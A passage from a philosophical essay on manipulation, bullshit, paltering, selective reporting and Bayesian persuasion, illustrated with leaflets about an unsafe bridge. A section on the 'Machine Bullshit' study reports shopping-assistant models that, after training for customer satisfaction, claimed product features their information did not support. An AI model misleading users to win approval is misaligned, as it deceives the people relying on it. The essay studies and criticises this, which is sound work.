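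It is also unclear whether a reason has to be good given what the reader knows or given the facts. Someone who has read D and trusts it has a good reason, given what she knows, to fear that the bridge will collapse. Given the facts, the accident is no reason to fear this, because it was invented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that definitions of this kind are hard to assess until their defenders say which sense they mean.

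### Pressure

Some tactics that people call manipulative, such as nagging, sulking and peer pressure, involve neither secrecy nor trickery. In 1986, the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms with her, though she hasn't convinced him that he should.

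Pressure matters less in writing meant to change beliefs. Even in this example, it changes what the patient does but not what he thinks, and a resident can throw a leaflet away. Text can still make disagreement uncomfortable, which Nguyen calls epistemic intimidation. "Only a fool would drive across" is a mild example.

### One definition or none

Trickery and pressure seem very different, so it is puzzling that people call both manipulation. In the Mistake Account, published in 2025, Noggle proposed that both work by inducing mistakes. Tricks lead people into faulty beliefs, emotions or patterns of attention, while pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement. It is uncertain whether pressure works this way. For leaflets, the new account gives much the same answers as the 1996 definition, because leaflets exert so little pressure.

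In a book published the same year, Cohen argues that no set of conditions covers every case. He thinks people call an influence manipulative when it seems apt to describe it as operating someone like a mechanism, a description that recalls Kant's complaint about orators. The description fits better when the influence has more of certain features, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, being hidden, having effects the target doesn't want, and departing from what people expect in the situation. No single feature is necessary, and there is no sharp line where manipulation begins.

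Todd also finds it plausible that cases of manipulation share only a family resemblance. Barnhill was tempted by a similar view, and joked that she would fall back on it when readers raised many counterexamples to her own definition.

If Cohen is right, there will sometimes be no definite answer to whether an influence is manipulative. Barnhill later suggests that, for many practical purposes, this question matters less than which feature of the influence people are complaining about. This is good advice for writers. If residents complain that a leaflet hid who paid for it, or made them more afraid than the danger justified, the writer can check the complaint and correct the leaflet without first having to ask what they mean by "manipulative".

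### The bridge leaflets

The table applies four of the definitions to texts about the bridge. It assumes that the writers know which of their claims are true and why their texts persuade people.

| Text | Bypasses reason | Hidden influence | Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Fails to track reasons (Gorin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator's leaflet | No | No | No | No |
| Leaflet B, if the explanation of corrosion persuades | No | No, if the influence must depend on secrecy | No | Yes |
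| Leaflet B, if the red headline persuades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaflet D | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse's poster | Only if every non-rational influence counts | No | Only if she wants more fear than the danger warrants | Only if she chose it purely for its effect |
| Hired writer's argument | No | Yes, if he hides his fee | Yes, if he hides contrary evidence | Yes |

If manipulation means bypassing reason, Leaflet D isn't manipulative, because residents can reason correctly from its false report of a collapse. Barnhill wouldn't call the report manipulative either, but only because she classes lies separately. Neither view excuses the leaflet, since a writer can wrong readers without manipulating them.

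When B persuades people by explaining corrosion, it is manipulative only under Gorin's definition. A resident who has understood the explanation is no worse off for having read it, though she may object that the tester would have printed D just as readily. It seems more accurate to say that the tester used a bad method than that the tester manipulated her.

The answer for the poster depends partly on the chance of a collapse, which the poster leaves out. If the engineers put the chance of a collapse this winter at one in ten, parents frightened enough to keep their children off the bus are reacting sensibly. If the chance is one in a million, the picture will probably frighten them too much. The nurse could mostly fix this by printing the engineers' estimate under the picture.

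The definitions also give different results for a careless tester who doesn't notice the errors in D. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, the tester isn't acting manipulatively because they never tried to give residents beliefs that the tester considered faulty. Under an objective standard, the beliefs are faulty regardless of what the tester thought.

The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same difficulty about an algorithm that tests different content on users and keeps whatever makes them more likely to vote for a certain candidate. The algorithm has no intentions, but it may select influences that would seem manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers conclude that it can't manipulate anyone, while others conclude that manipulation doesn't require intent. A third possibility is to blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent this, and by that standard the tester is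 at fault for running the contest without checking the drafts.

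## Indifference to truth and to reasons

A tester who runs a contest between unchecked leaflets may be at fault for ignoring whether the bridge is really unsafe, or for ignoring whether the winning leaflet gives residents any reason to think so. Philosophers have treated both as faults, but the phrase "regardless of truth" covers only the first.

### Bullshit

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, describes a Fourth of July orator who declares that the Founding Fathers, under divine guidance, created a new beginning for mankind. The orator wants his audience to think he is a patriot, and doesn't really care what they believe about the Founding Fathers. He isn't lying, because he isn't trying to give anyone beliefs about history that he thinks are false.

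Frankfurt also retells a story about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. His friend Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out, told him she felt like a run-over dog, and he replied in disgust that she didn't know how a run-over dog feels. He may have been joking, but if he meant it, Frankfurt says, he objected that she was describing something and "not even trying" to get it right. He wasn't accusing her of lying or even of making a careless mistake.

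Frankfurt calls "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit (quoted in Stokke and Fallis, 2025, *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*). A liar has to keep track of what he thinks is true in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, which may turn out to be true. Frankfurt considered bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lies. One reason to agree is that anyone who discovers that a man always lies about bridges can learn about them by believing the opposite of what he says, but this doesn't work with a bullshitter.

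Frankfurt observes that advertising, public relations and politics employ craftsmen who use market research, opinion polls and psychological tests to get every word exactly right, even though the word "bullshit" suggests something sloppy. The tester is one of these craftsmen. Their work is lax only in that they don't hold themselves to the facts.

Frankfurt at first treated lies and bullshit as separate, but later accepted that they overlap. An advertiser who doesn't care about the truth may happen to know that his product is bad, and if he calls it good, he is both lying and bullshitting. Stokke and Fallis explore a test for such cases, in which a speaker is not guided by the truth if she would make the same statement for the same reasons whether or not she believed it.

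In one of Stokke and Fallis's examples, Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella, so she tells him that it always rains in Chicago at this time of year, which she believes is false. She would have said it for the same reason even if she had believed it, so she is both lying and bullshitting. In another, Jerry wants to stay at home and watch television, so he tells Ben that he can't come to dinner because he is eating with his mother. If he really had been eating with his mother, he would have said so because it was true, so he is lying but not bullshitting. Stokke and Fallis admit that it is hard to show that Louise and Jerry really differ in this way.

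The difference matters little to the listener. Both speakers are truth-indifferent in the sense that they would have said the same thing whether it was true or false, which limits what others can infer from their words. Ben therefore learns as little about Jerry's evening as Tom does about the weather.

### Ignoring the reader's reasons

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influence that aims at some goal by means that were not chosen to reveal reasons to the target. He calls this the indifference view. A manipulator, on this view, chooses his words because they work. Klenk used to call this indifference carelessness, but he dropped the word because it suggested laziness, and manipulators often plan with great care.

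Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, compares manipulation with bullshit. A bullshitter doesn't care whether his statements are true, and a manipulator doesn't care whether his method reveals people's reasons to them. For Klenk, a method reveals reasons if, by helping people recognise their reasons, it makes them more likely to do or believe what those reasons support. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this, as can arguments. The nurse's poster of the falling school bus would therefore not count as manipulation if she chose it to help parents grasp what is at stake.

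Someone can be indifferent to the truth of a conclusion without being indifferent to reasons, and the reverse is also possible.

| Persuader | Would drop the conclusion if it were false | Would change the method if it gave people no reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor who says "90% survive" only because patients then agree to an operation they need | Yes | No |
| Debating student who argues for a side chosen by coin toss, using only arguments she thinks are good | No | Yes |
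| Tester without a ban on false claims | No | No |

The debating student argues for her conclusion whether or not it is true, but she seems harmless because her listeners know about the coin and she cares whether her supporting statements are true and relevant. The doctor cares about the truth and still does something questionable. So "regardless of truth" describes people's worry poorly unless it also covers indifference to whether the supporting statements are true and relevant, and even then it leaves out the doctor.

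### The politician with good arguments

A politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes is a harder case. The original version is in Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014). A presidential candidate called Green cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on that issue. She asks polling experts what voters want, adopts the most popular position on everything else and argues for it persuasively. Once elected, she starts cutting emissions, which most of her voters oppose. Gorin supposes that the popular policies are also the right ones, so the voters had good reasons to support them, but he still thinks Green acted manipulatively.

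However, Green hides what she plans to do in office, and that alone might explain why people object. The politician in Klenk's version has no secret programme. She argues well for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it, and Klenk thinks she manipulates the voters too.

In the politician's defence, she has given voters real reasons. They can check her arguments, repeat them to others and go on believing them after she leaves office. If they discovered her motives, they would have grounds to doubt her promises but not her arguments. A public that responds to good arguments also benefits from politicians like her, because it gets good arguments even from people who don't care about the subject.

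The objection to a speaker who uses sound arguments only because they win votes is that she would lie if lies worked better. Suppose she speaks on 100 subjects, and a sound argument wins more votes on 70 of them while a false one wins more on the other 30. A voter who can check everything she says will accept the 70 sound arguments and reject the rest, but one who has to trust her will be misled 30 times without knowing which. Voters depend on their own judgment of arguments for protection, and she would exploit any weakness in it.

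Stokke and Fallis point out that if Jerry really were having dinner with his mother, it would be odd to rebuke him by saying that he would have lied to get out of the invitation. His willingness to lie means only that Ben can't trust him in general. The politician's willingness to lie likewise gives voters a reason not to take her word for things, but it isn't a flaw in an argument they can follow for themselves. She is worse than Jerry in one respect, because even when her arguments are sound, she doesn't give them for that reason. By the test that Louise failed, this still counts as bullshitting.

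### What the tester did that the investigator did not

Her defenders can be right about the arguments while her critics are right about her. The same distinction applies to the investigator's leaflet and the identical leaflet B. A resident who follows the explanation of corrosion learns as much from either. But most residents won't check the statement that the engineers' firm will not bid for the new bridge, and they have less reason to believe it if it comes from the tester, unless they know that the tester checks such statements.

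Unlike the investigator, however, the tester used a method that would have given residents a worse leaflet if a worse one had scored higher. How much worse it could have been depends on what the tester checks. Without any checks, the tester would have given residents D.

The tester also lets residents assume that somebody wrote the leaflet to inform them. Frankfurt thinks bullshitters always misrepresent themselves in some way, and this would be how the tester does it. A line at the bottom explaining how the leaflet was chosen would correct that assumption, but the tester would still have risked giving residents false beliefs.

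These complaints apply even when nothing goes wrong. In a story of Gorin's, a man gives someone good advice only to prepare for a lie, but has to leave the country before he can tell it. Gorin still thinks the man was manipulating his target.

### Function and intention

In a large campaign, one person may draft the leaflets, another test them on samples, and a computer pick the one that performs best. If manipulation requires a bad intention, it may be impossible to find anyone involved who had one.

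Klenk therefore speaks of an influence's function instead, meaning the effect that explains why the influence takes the form it does. Some websites make it very hard to cancel a subscription because the difficulty keeps customers paying, whatever any particular designer had in mind. The function of the system that picks the next video on YouTube is to keep people watching. If it offers someone an extremist video, it does so because the video was likely to hold their attention, regardless of whether they had any reason to watch it.

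The same question applies to a leaflet. Residents received D rather than A because D scored higher. That explanation is complete without any reference to truth or reasons, even if the tester made the errors in D by accident and would be horrified to learn of them. *The Polite Liar* (2025) extends Frankfurt's account in a similar way, using "bullshit without bullshitter" for any process that rewards statements for seeming convincing, regardless of their accuracy.

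The case is less clear when the drafter and the tester have different aims. Suppose the investigator writes leaflet B to explain corrosion, and the tester enters it in the contest. The leaflet's content comes from the investigator's wish to explain, but it reaches the residents because of its score. The sensible conclusion is that the investigator manipulated nobody, though the selection was indifferent to reasons.

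Even if false claims were banned, B's whole score might come from the red headline. The tester could check by trying a version with the red headline and no explanation of corrosion. If that version also scored 7 points, a tester who cared about giving reasons would print the explanation under a plain headline, even if this combination scored lower.

Readers can also have a complaint when nobody intended to wrong them. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, imagines Shakespeare's *Othello* with Iago as a machine. Othello's belief that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful would be no better if it came from a machine. Even if the belief were true, he could still complain about how he came to hold it.

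Klenk proposes that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. If Othello had formed the same belief because of a bad dream, the result would still have been tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him. If the red headline frightened a resident into a true belief about the bridge, she could also complain of manipulation, as long as she was entitled to something better than that.

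### Does the view condemn too much?

The indifference view counts much of the influence in ordinary life as manipulation. It seems to imply, for example, that the bus company with the accurate fare comparison is manipulating its customers. Klenk replies that an influence can be manipulative without being wrong. Lovers manipulate each other harmlessly, and so do parents who get small children to do things without explaining why. Manipulation is wrong, he says, when the situation calls for persuasion instead.

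This reply makes the view easier to accept but also weaker. If the bus company and the tester both manipulate people, then calling the tester manipulative is not in itself a criticism. Someone has to explain why residents deciding whether to cross a bridge are entitled to reasons when people choosing between a bus and a car may not be. Klenk says it remains a key challenge to avoid classing too many AI systems as manipulative.

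He rejects the stricter requirement that influencers must care whether the result is good for the other person. A marketer who puts up a poster describing the actual benefits of a new medicine doesn't need to care about the goals of everyone who walks past. The bus company might escape criticism on similar grounds if it chose the comparison to show people why the bus is cheaper.

Another objection is that the ideal of revealing reasons is too vague. Klenk accepts that it needs more work, and suggests comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen if they had wanted to reveal reasons. The comparison works well for D, since nobody who wanted to reveal reasons to residents would invent a collapse. It is less helpful for a photograph of a cracked girder, because such a person might or might not include it.

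An earlier formulation in Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* is more exact. To avoid manipulating people, an influencer must be ready to change methods if the current one doesn't reveal reasons, and the chosen method must also be one that would reveal them. Read literally, the second condition has the odd result that an honest investigator counts as manipulative if their explanation of corrosion is too muddled to help anyone. The 2024 version avoids this problem because it depends only on which aim explains the choice of method.

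Views that focus on the influencer may also give little guidance to someone who wants to behave well. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, makes this objection to Robert Noggle's 1996 definition, under which a manipulator moves people away from what the manipulator considers ideal for them. Werner imagines a racist school principal who sincerely thinks a student from an oppressed group should fear him. By Noggle's definition, the principal probably isn't manipulating her when he frightens her.

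The definition raises a different problem for a conscientious writer. If she asks what she would consider ideal in the reader's place while keeping her own values, she may overlook what matters to the reader. But she is no longer applying her own ideals if she imagines having the reader's values too. Werner argues that the definition doesn't determine which approach she should take.

Some of the difficulty Werner raises also applies to the indifference view, although Werner is not writing about it. If residents love the bridge because their grandparents built it, the investigator has to decide whether that is a reason to keep it open or only a feeling. To apply Klenk's view, though, she doesn't need to know what would be ideal for the residents, as she would for Noggle's. She can ask herself whether she would still print a sentence that persuaded them but gave them no reasons to weigh. Other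 people can't easily check her answer, whereas they can check a contest by asking to see its selection rule.

### A bullshit index

A rule can leave out truth in principle while the texts it selects stay accurate in practice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference in what language models actually say. Their bullshit index compares what a model claims with what it appears to believe:

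BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ<sub>1</sub> is the model's average belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the statements it claims are true, and μ<sub>0</sub> is its average belief in those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The result, r, is a correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims.

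Suppose three models each consider four statements, and all of them give the statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Model | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | r | Bullshit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | "True" | "True" | "False" | "False" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Lying | "False" | "False" | "True" | "True" | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Indifferent | "True" | "False" | "False" | "True" | 0 | 1 |

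For the truthful model, the two averages are 0.8 and 0.2 and σ is 0.316, so r is (0.6 / 0.316) × 0.5, or 0.95. The liar gets the same index as the truthful model because its claims depend just as closely on its beliefs. Frankfurt distinguished liars from bullshitters on this basis. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake also gets a low index.

Liang and colleagues applied the index to AI shopping assistants. A customer who could see only the prices of three products asked about a particular feature. The assistant had a private description of the products. The description said that the cheapest product had the feature in a third of the 3,600 scenarios, said that it didn't in another third, and left the matter open in the rest. The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly. Here it rewarded immediate customer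 satisfaction. The table gives the results for one model, Llama-3-8b.

| What the assistant's information said | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant's information supported about 73% of its claims that a product had the feature. After training, it supported 39%. The bullshit index rose by about 0.29, and customers were more satisfied. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that its beliefs about the products had changed little, so Liang and colleagues concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

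The index treats the probability that a model gives to the first word or symbol of a multiple-choice answer as the model's belief, but people disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu deny that they do and define AI bullshit by the designers' intentions. The formula also gives no value for a speaker who always makes the same claim. A campaigner who says that every bridge is unsafe would be a clear case of indifference, but μ<sub>0</sub> would not exist.

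On a second set of scenarios, GPT-4o scored 0.987 and GPT-4o-mini 0.952. Liang and colleagues point out that scores so close to 1 leave little room to detect an increase when they change the instructions. The scores are also hard to interpret because the assistant had negative information about the product in every scenario, so its beliefs may have varied too little to correlate with anything.

More fundamentally, the index measures what a speaker claimed under one set of incentives. As long as sound arguments win votes, Gorin's kind of politician says what she believes and would score close to 0. To see whether that would change, an experimenter would have to change what voters reward and measure her again. The shopping experiment did something similar by rewarding the assistant for pleasing customers. Even then, the index would show only whether she had stopped tracking the truth, not whether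 she cared about giving voters reasons.

Later researchers have tried other measures. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks models to rate separately how strongly they would defend an answer and how likely it is to be true. The two ratings can show that a model would firmly defend an answer it considers improbable, without researchers having to infer its beliefs from probabilities. However, this method relies on the model to report its beliefs honestly.

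*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models answered four-option questions as a truth-teller, a liar and a bullshitter. In the bullshitter role, all three models' accuracy differed significantly from the 25% expected from random picking. The models also produced more reasoning in that role than as truth-tellers, and usually about as much as they did as liars. The researchers had expected bullshitters to reason least, since they wouldn't need to keep track of the truth.

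Random answers are a poor model of bullshit, though, because bullshit has a purpose. Frankfurt's orator chooses his words to impress a crowd, and the tester chooses leaflets by their scores. Someone who had to pick answers with no purpose might well find it difficult.

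## Misleading readers with true statements

A tester who removes every false claim can still mislead people. Suppose the tester replaces the invented collapse in leaflet D with "Last March the next valley closed its identical bridge to all traffic." This is true, because the bridge closed for one afternoon for a cycle race. But residents who read the sentence in a leaflet about corrosion will assume that the bridge was failing, and someone who checks only whether each sentence is true will approve it.

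### Lying, paltering and keeping quiet

To lie is to state something you believe to be false. *Liar!* (Webber, 2013) uses "mislead" to mean saying something with the intention that it suggest something false. What a statement suggests in context, beyond what it states or logically implies, is called a conversational implicature. Readers work it out by assuming that the writer is trying to be informative. Residents wouldn't expect a writer who wanted to inform them about old girders to mention a closure for a cycle race, so they conclude that the closure had something to do with safety.

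Paltering is misleading someone with statements that are each true. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, give the example of President Bill Clinton, who told an interviewer in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" between him and Monica Lewinsky. There had been one, but it had ended months earlier. Rogers and colleagues distinguish paltering from lying and from what they call lying by omission, which is letting a mistake stand.

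| Act | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | States something false | "An identical bridge in the next valley collapsed" |
| Paltering | States something true that suggests something false | "The next valley closed its identical bridge" |
| Lying by omission | Lets a mistake stand | A resident says, "I suppose that bridge was failing," and the writer doesn't correct her |

Withholding information does not always deceive. Cohen cites James Mahon's distinction between deceiving people and keeping them in the dark. A resident who never hears about the other bridge has no false belief about it. Thomas Carson adds that withholding information can deceive if people clearly expect it, or if the person withholding it has promised it or has a professional duty to give it. An engineer who leaves a cracked girder out of an inspection report deceives the council, but a neighbour who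 doesn't mention it when inviting guests to the bridge's centenary party probably doesn't deceive them.

### Is misleading better than lying?

In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul argues that misleading someone is no better than lying to them if everything else is equal, except in certain very special contexts. Many people think it is less bad. According to Webber's (2023) summary, her grounds are that the two need not differ in what the speaker intends, in the outcome or, to any significant degree, in the means. The two sentences about the next valley fit her argument well. Whether the writer invents a collapse or mentions the closure, the writer wants residents to think that a bridge like theirs has failed, and they end up thinking so.

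One traditional reply is that people who have been misled share the blame, because they drew the false conclusion themselves. Webber rejects this in *Liar!*, saying that people in a conversation are obliged to assume that the others are cooperating, so drawing the conclusion isn't really optional. A victim's share of responsibility also doesn't generally make a harm less bad, just as leaving a window open doesn't excuse the burglar.

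Webber still thinks society has good reason to condemn lying more strongly than misleading, because a liar damages more of his own credibility. When people catch someone misleading them, they should stop trusting what he suggests but can still trust what he states. But if they catch him lying, they can't trust his suggestions either, since his statements may be false. Webber's example is an interview in which the journalist Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former British Home Secretary, the same yes-or-no question twelve times. Howard never answered it. Viewers could see that he was trying to suggest the answer was "no" but was unwilling to say so. Webber thinks this unwillingness may even have made Howard's plain statements more credible.

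Webber uses the same reasoning to dispute Frankfurt's view that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lying. Someone who asserts things he neither believes nor disbelieves can't be trusted to say only what he believes, but we can still expect him not to say what he thinks is false. Webber therefore ranks this kind of assertion as worse than misleading but not as bad as lying.

His argument is weaker for leaflets than for interviews. A listener who suspects a misleading hint can ask a direct question, as Paxman did, and the speaker must then lie, confess or visibly dodge. A resident can't question a leaflet, so she is less able to protect herself from a writer who misleads without lying. She can still look up the closure and find out about the race.

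In *What's the Good of Language?*, Sam Berstler defends the traditional view on grounds of fairness. The argument starts from David Lewis's theory that words have their meanings because speakers follow a convention of truthfulness and hearers a convention of trust. A liar benefits from the convention while breaking it, which is unfair to everyone who keeps it. A misleader keeps it, because his words are true. In *Lying, Misleading, and Fairness*, Viebahn (2022) replies that some lies aren't unfair in this way, and that fairness isn't the only morally relevant difference between lying and misleading. In *The Wrong of Lying and The Good of Language*, Haas (2023) finds Berstler's argument compelling but objects to the account of meaning it relies on.

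Clea Rees argues in *Better Lie* that misleading is generally worse than lying. A liar needs his victim only to accept what he says, but a misleader also needs her to work out what he must have meant, and so exploits her willingness to treat him as a helpful partner. The sentence about the closed bridge fits this argument, since a resident who read it without asking why the writer had included it would have come to no harm.

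None of these arguments makes the closure sentence acceptable. Even if Webber and Berstler are right that a lie would have been worse, the writer still intentionally gave the residents a false belief.

### How people judge paltering

Rogers and colleagues tested whether people prefer paltering to lying. They asked 550 Americans to imagine selling a used car online. The car ran smoothly and had started the previous week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit, but twice in the last year it had failed to start and needed a mechanic. A buyer asked, "Has this car ever had problems?" Half the participants chose between the truth and a lie ("This car has never had problems"). The others chose between the truth and a palter, which mentioned only that the car ran smoothly and had started in the cold.

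Participants earned a dollar if they made the sale, and the researchers set the chance of a sale at 30% for the truth, 60% for the palter and 80% for the lie. Although the lie was more likely to earn the dollar, only 55% of those offered the lie chose it, compared with 71% of those offered the palter. Participants also rated the palter as more ethical, at 4.05 on a seven-point scale against 2.12 for the lie.

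The people who were misled were much less forgiving. In another experiment, 80 students each played the owner of land worth far more for commercial building than for housing. Each negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers and who planned to build commercially. When the student asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer admitted them, lied, or paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

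| Buyer's answer | Students who realised the plan was commercial | Lowest price they would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after they learned the plan (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter worked about as well as the lie, and the differences between the two rows were not statistically significant. But with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

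Paltering also put deals at risk before anyone exposed it. Rogers and colleagues had 98 pairs negotiate online over similar land. They told some buyers to palter about their plans and others to answer honestly, though a fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway. In completed deals, buyers told to palter made about $1.6 million more in the simulated sale. But 15% of their negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 2% for buyers told to be honest, and the two groups did equally well when failed negotiations were included. Afterwards, the buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their sellers, who had by then learned the truth, rated it at 2.8.

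These results seem to count against Webber, who predicts that a misleader keeps some of the credibility a liar loses. In the face-to-face experiment, trust fell by 1.9 points after a palter came to light and by 2.2 after a lie. However, the students rated only their overall trust in the buyer. To test Webber's claim, an experimenter would have to ask them separately whether they would believe the buyer's next plain statement. A survey also cannot settle whether misleading is as wrong as lying, but it does show that writers who mislead should not expect readers to excuse them because every word was true.

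Paltering seems worse when it answers a direct question. When 255 people imagined having paltered about a car's engine, they judged themselves less ethical if the buyer had asked about the engine than if they had volunteered the remark. Leaflet writers usually volunteer their claims, but a writer who puts the sentence about the closure under the heading "Is the bridge safe?" has asked the question for the residents.

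In the same paper, 52% of 184 executives reported paltering in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% reported lying that often. This survey needs more caution than the experiments. Harvard later concluded that one of the paper's five authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other studies, which she denies. On *Living #49*, a Many Co-Authors page about who collected the paper's data, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect the data for this survey but for none of the paper's other studies, and the fourth doesn't know.

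### Ten studies of the bridge

A writer can also mislead by choosing which evidence to pass on. Suppose ten teams have studied the bridge independently. Each team was twice as likely to find dangerous weakness if the bridge is unsafe as if it is sound, and twice as likely to find none if it is sound as if it is unsafe. Five teams found weakness and five didn't.

A resident starts at even odds (50%) that the bridge is unsafe. Each study that found weakness doubles those odds, and each of the others halves them. If she reads all ten, the odds double five times and halve five times, so she ends at 50% again.

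Now suppose a writer describes only the five studies that found weakness. A resident who thinks these are all the evidence doubles her odds five times, from 1:1 to 32:1, so her confidence rises from 50% to about 97%. Every sentence she read was true and she calculated correctly, but the ten studies together should not have changed her confidence at all. A tester who bans false claims and ranks leaflets by how much they shift belief would print this leaflet ahead of one describing all ten studies. An AI system restricted to true claims could select evidence in the same way.

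A resident can correct for the selection if she knows that there were ten studies and that the writer reports all the favourable ones and no others. She then infers that the other five found no weakness, and stays at even odds. The table shows how much the two readers' beliefs would differ if the studies had come out differently.

| Favourable studies reported | Reader who thinks these are all the studies | Reader who knows the total and the selection rule |
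|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 to 1 (89%) | 1 to 16 (6%) |
| 5 | 32 to 1 (97%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| 7 | 128 to 1 (99%) | 16 to 1 (94%) |

She needs to know both the rule and the total. If she knew only the rule, she couldn't work out the odds, because five favourable studies out of five would justify 32 to 1, but five out of twenty would justify only about 1 to 1,000. If she knew only the total, she couldn't tell whether the writer had picked the five at random, in which case 32 to 1 would be right.

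*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* makes the same point with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Yudkowsky imagines flipping it ten times and announcing that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If he had decided in advance to report those three flips, a listener should be 89% confident that the coin favours heads. If he reports every head he gets, she should be 6% confident, as in the top row of the table. Her conclusion should depend as much on his rule for choosing what to report as on what he says.

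In a comment under *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky says that a listener's confidence in a one-sided speaker's conclusion should rise with each new point, because the speaker might have had fewer, and drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because the listener now knows that he has no more. A resident's confidence should likewise drop when she turns over the leaflet and finds the back blank.

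*The Bottom Line* contrasts the hired arguer with a curious inquirer, who lists the signs on both boxes before writing down a probability. Given the ten studies, the inquirer would write 50%. That would rise to 94% if seven teams had found weakness and fall to 6% if only three had. The hired writer would print "unsafe" in every case, although an attentive resident could still learn something from how many studies he could cite.

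Readers can take this suspicion too far. Someone who has read all ten studies has no reason to suspect hidden ones when a leaflet cites five, and would be wrong to dismiss those five because the writer is biased. A resident who reads one leaflet listing the five unfavourable studies and another listing the five favourable ones also ends up with all the evidence, but this only works if each side has someone writing for it.

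### Persuading a judge who reasons perfectly

A well-informed reader can defend herself in the case of the ten studies, but Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that being well informed isn't always enough. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts only if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both initially think the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty.

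The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result. Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants.

The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that makes mistakes. Suppose it flags every guilty defendant and also flags innocent ones with probability p. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is

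0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7p)

The judge convicts if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7p to be at most 0.3. The largest p the prosecutor can choose is therefore 3/7. The results in 100 typical cases are as follows.

| Defendants | Flagged and convicted | Cleared and acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent. She makes no error in reasoning, since exactly half of the flagged defendants are guilty. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the two options are equally good. If she didn't, the prosecutor could persuade her by flagging very slightly fewer innocent people.)

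A rational judge's confidence in the defendant's guilt may rise or fall with the results of an investigation, but averaged over all the possible results it has to equal the 30% she started with. If she convicts only when she is at least 50% confident, no investigation can make her convict more than 60% of the time, because her average confidence would then be above 30%. The investigation that secures the most convictions leaves her exactly 50% confident when she convicts and certain of innocence when she acquits.

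A persuader can therefore optimise a message against a fully rational audience without lying. The judge's confidence in the defendant's guilt rises by 20 points in 60% of cases and falls by 30 points in the other 40%, so the average change is zero. The prosecutor still gains because the judge convicts only when her confidence reaches a threshold. Raising it from 30% to 50% changes her verdict, but letting it fall to zero doesn't hurt his case, because she would have acquitted anyway.

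She gains nothing from the investigation, because 70 of her 100 verdicts are correct, as many as if she had acquitted everybody without a hearing. An investigation that revealed the truth would have made all 100 correct.

A campaigner could do the same thing to the residents by commissioning a rust test that never misses a weak bridge but also fails three in seven sound ones. If the residents initially think there is a 30% chance that the bridge is unsafe, and stop crossing when they think the chance is 50%, they would stop crossing 60% of the time. The campaigner could publish the test's error rates and every result. Residents who understood the error rates wouldn't be misled, because they would correctly conclude from a failed test that the bridge had an even chance of being unsafe. They would object that the campaigner could have ordered a better test but chose one that suited the campaign.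 Disclosure can't fix this as it fixes the selection of five studies from ten, because nobody gathered the missing evidence.

The example depends on an unusually well-informed audience. Bayesian persuasion concerns people who understand how the information was produced and respond to it rationally (Kamenica, 2019). Few leaflet readers know the error rate of a rust test. A resident who took a failed test as proof would hold a false belief as well as a poorly informed one.

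### Leaving out facts that might mislead

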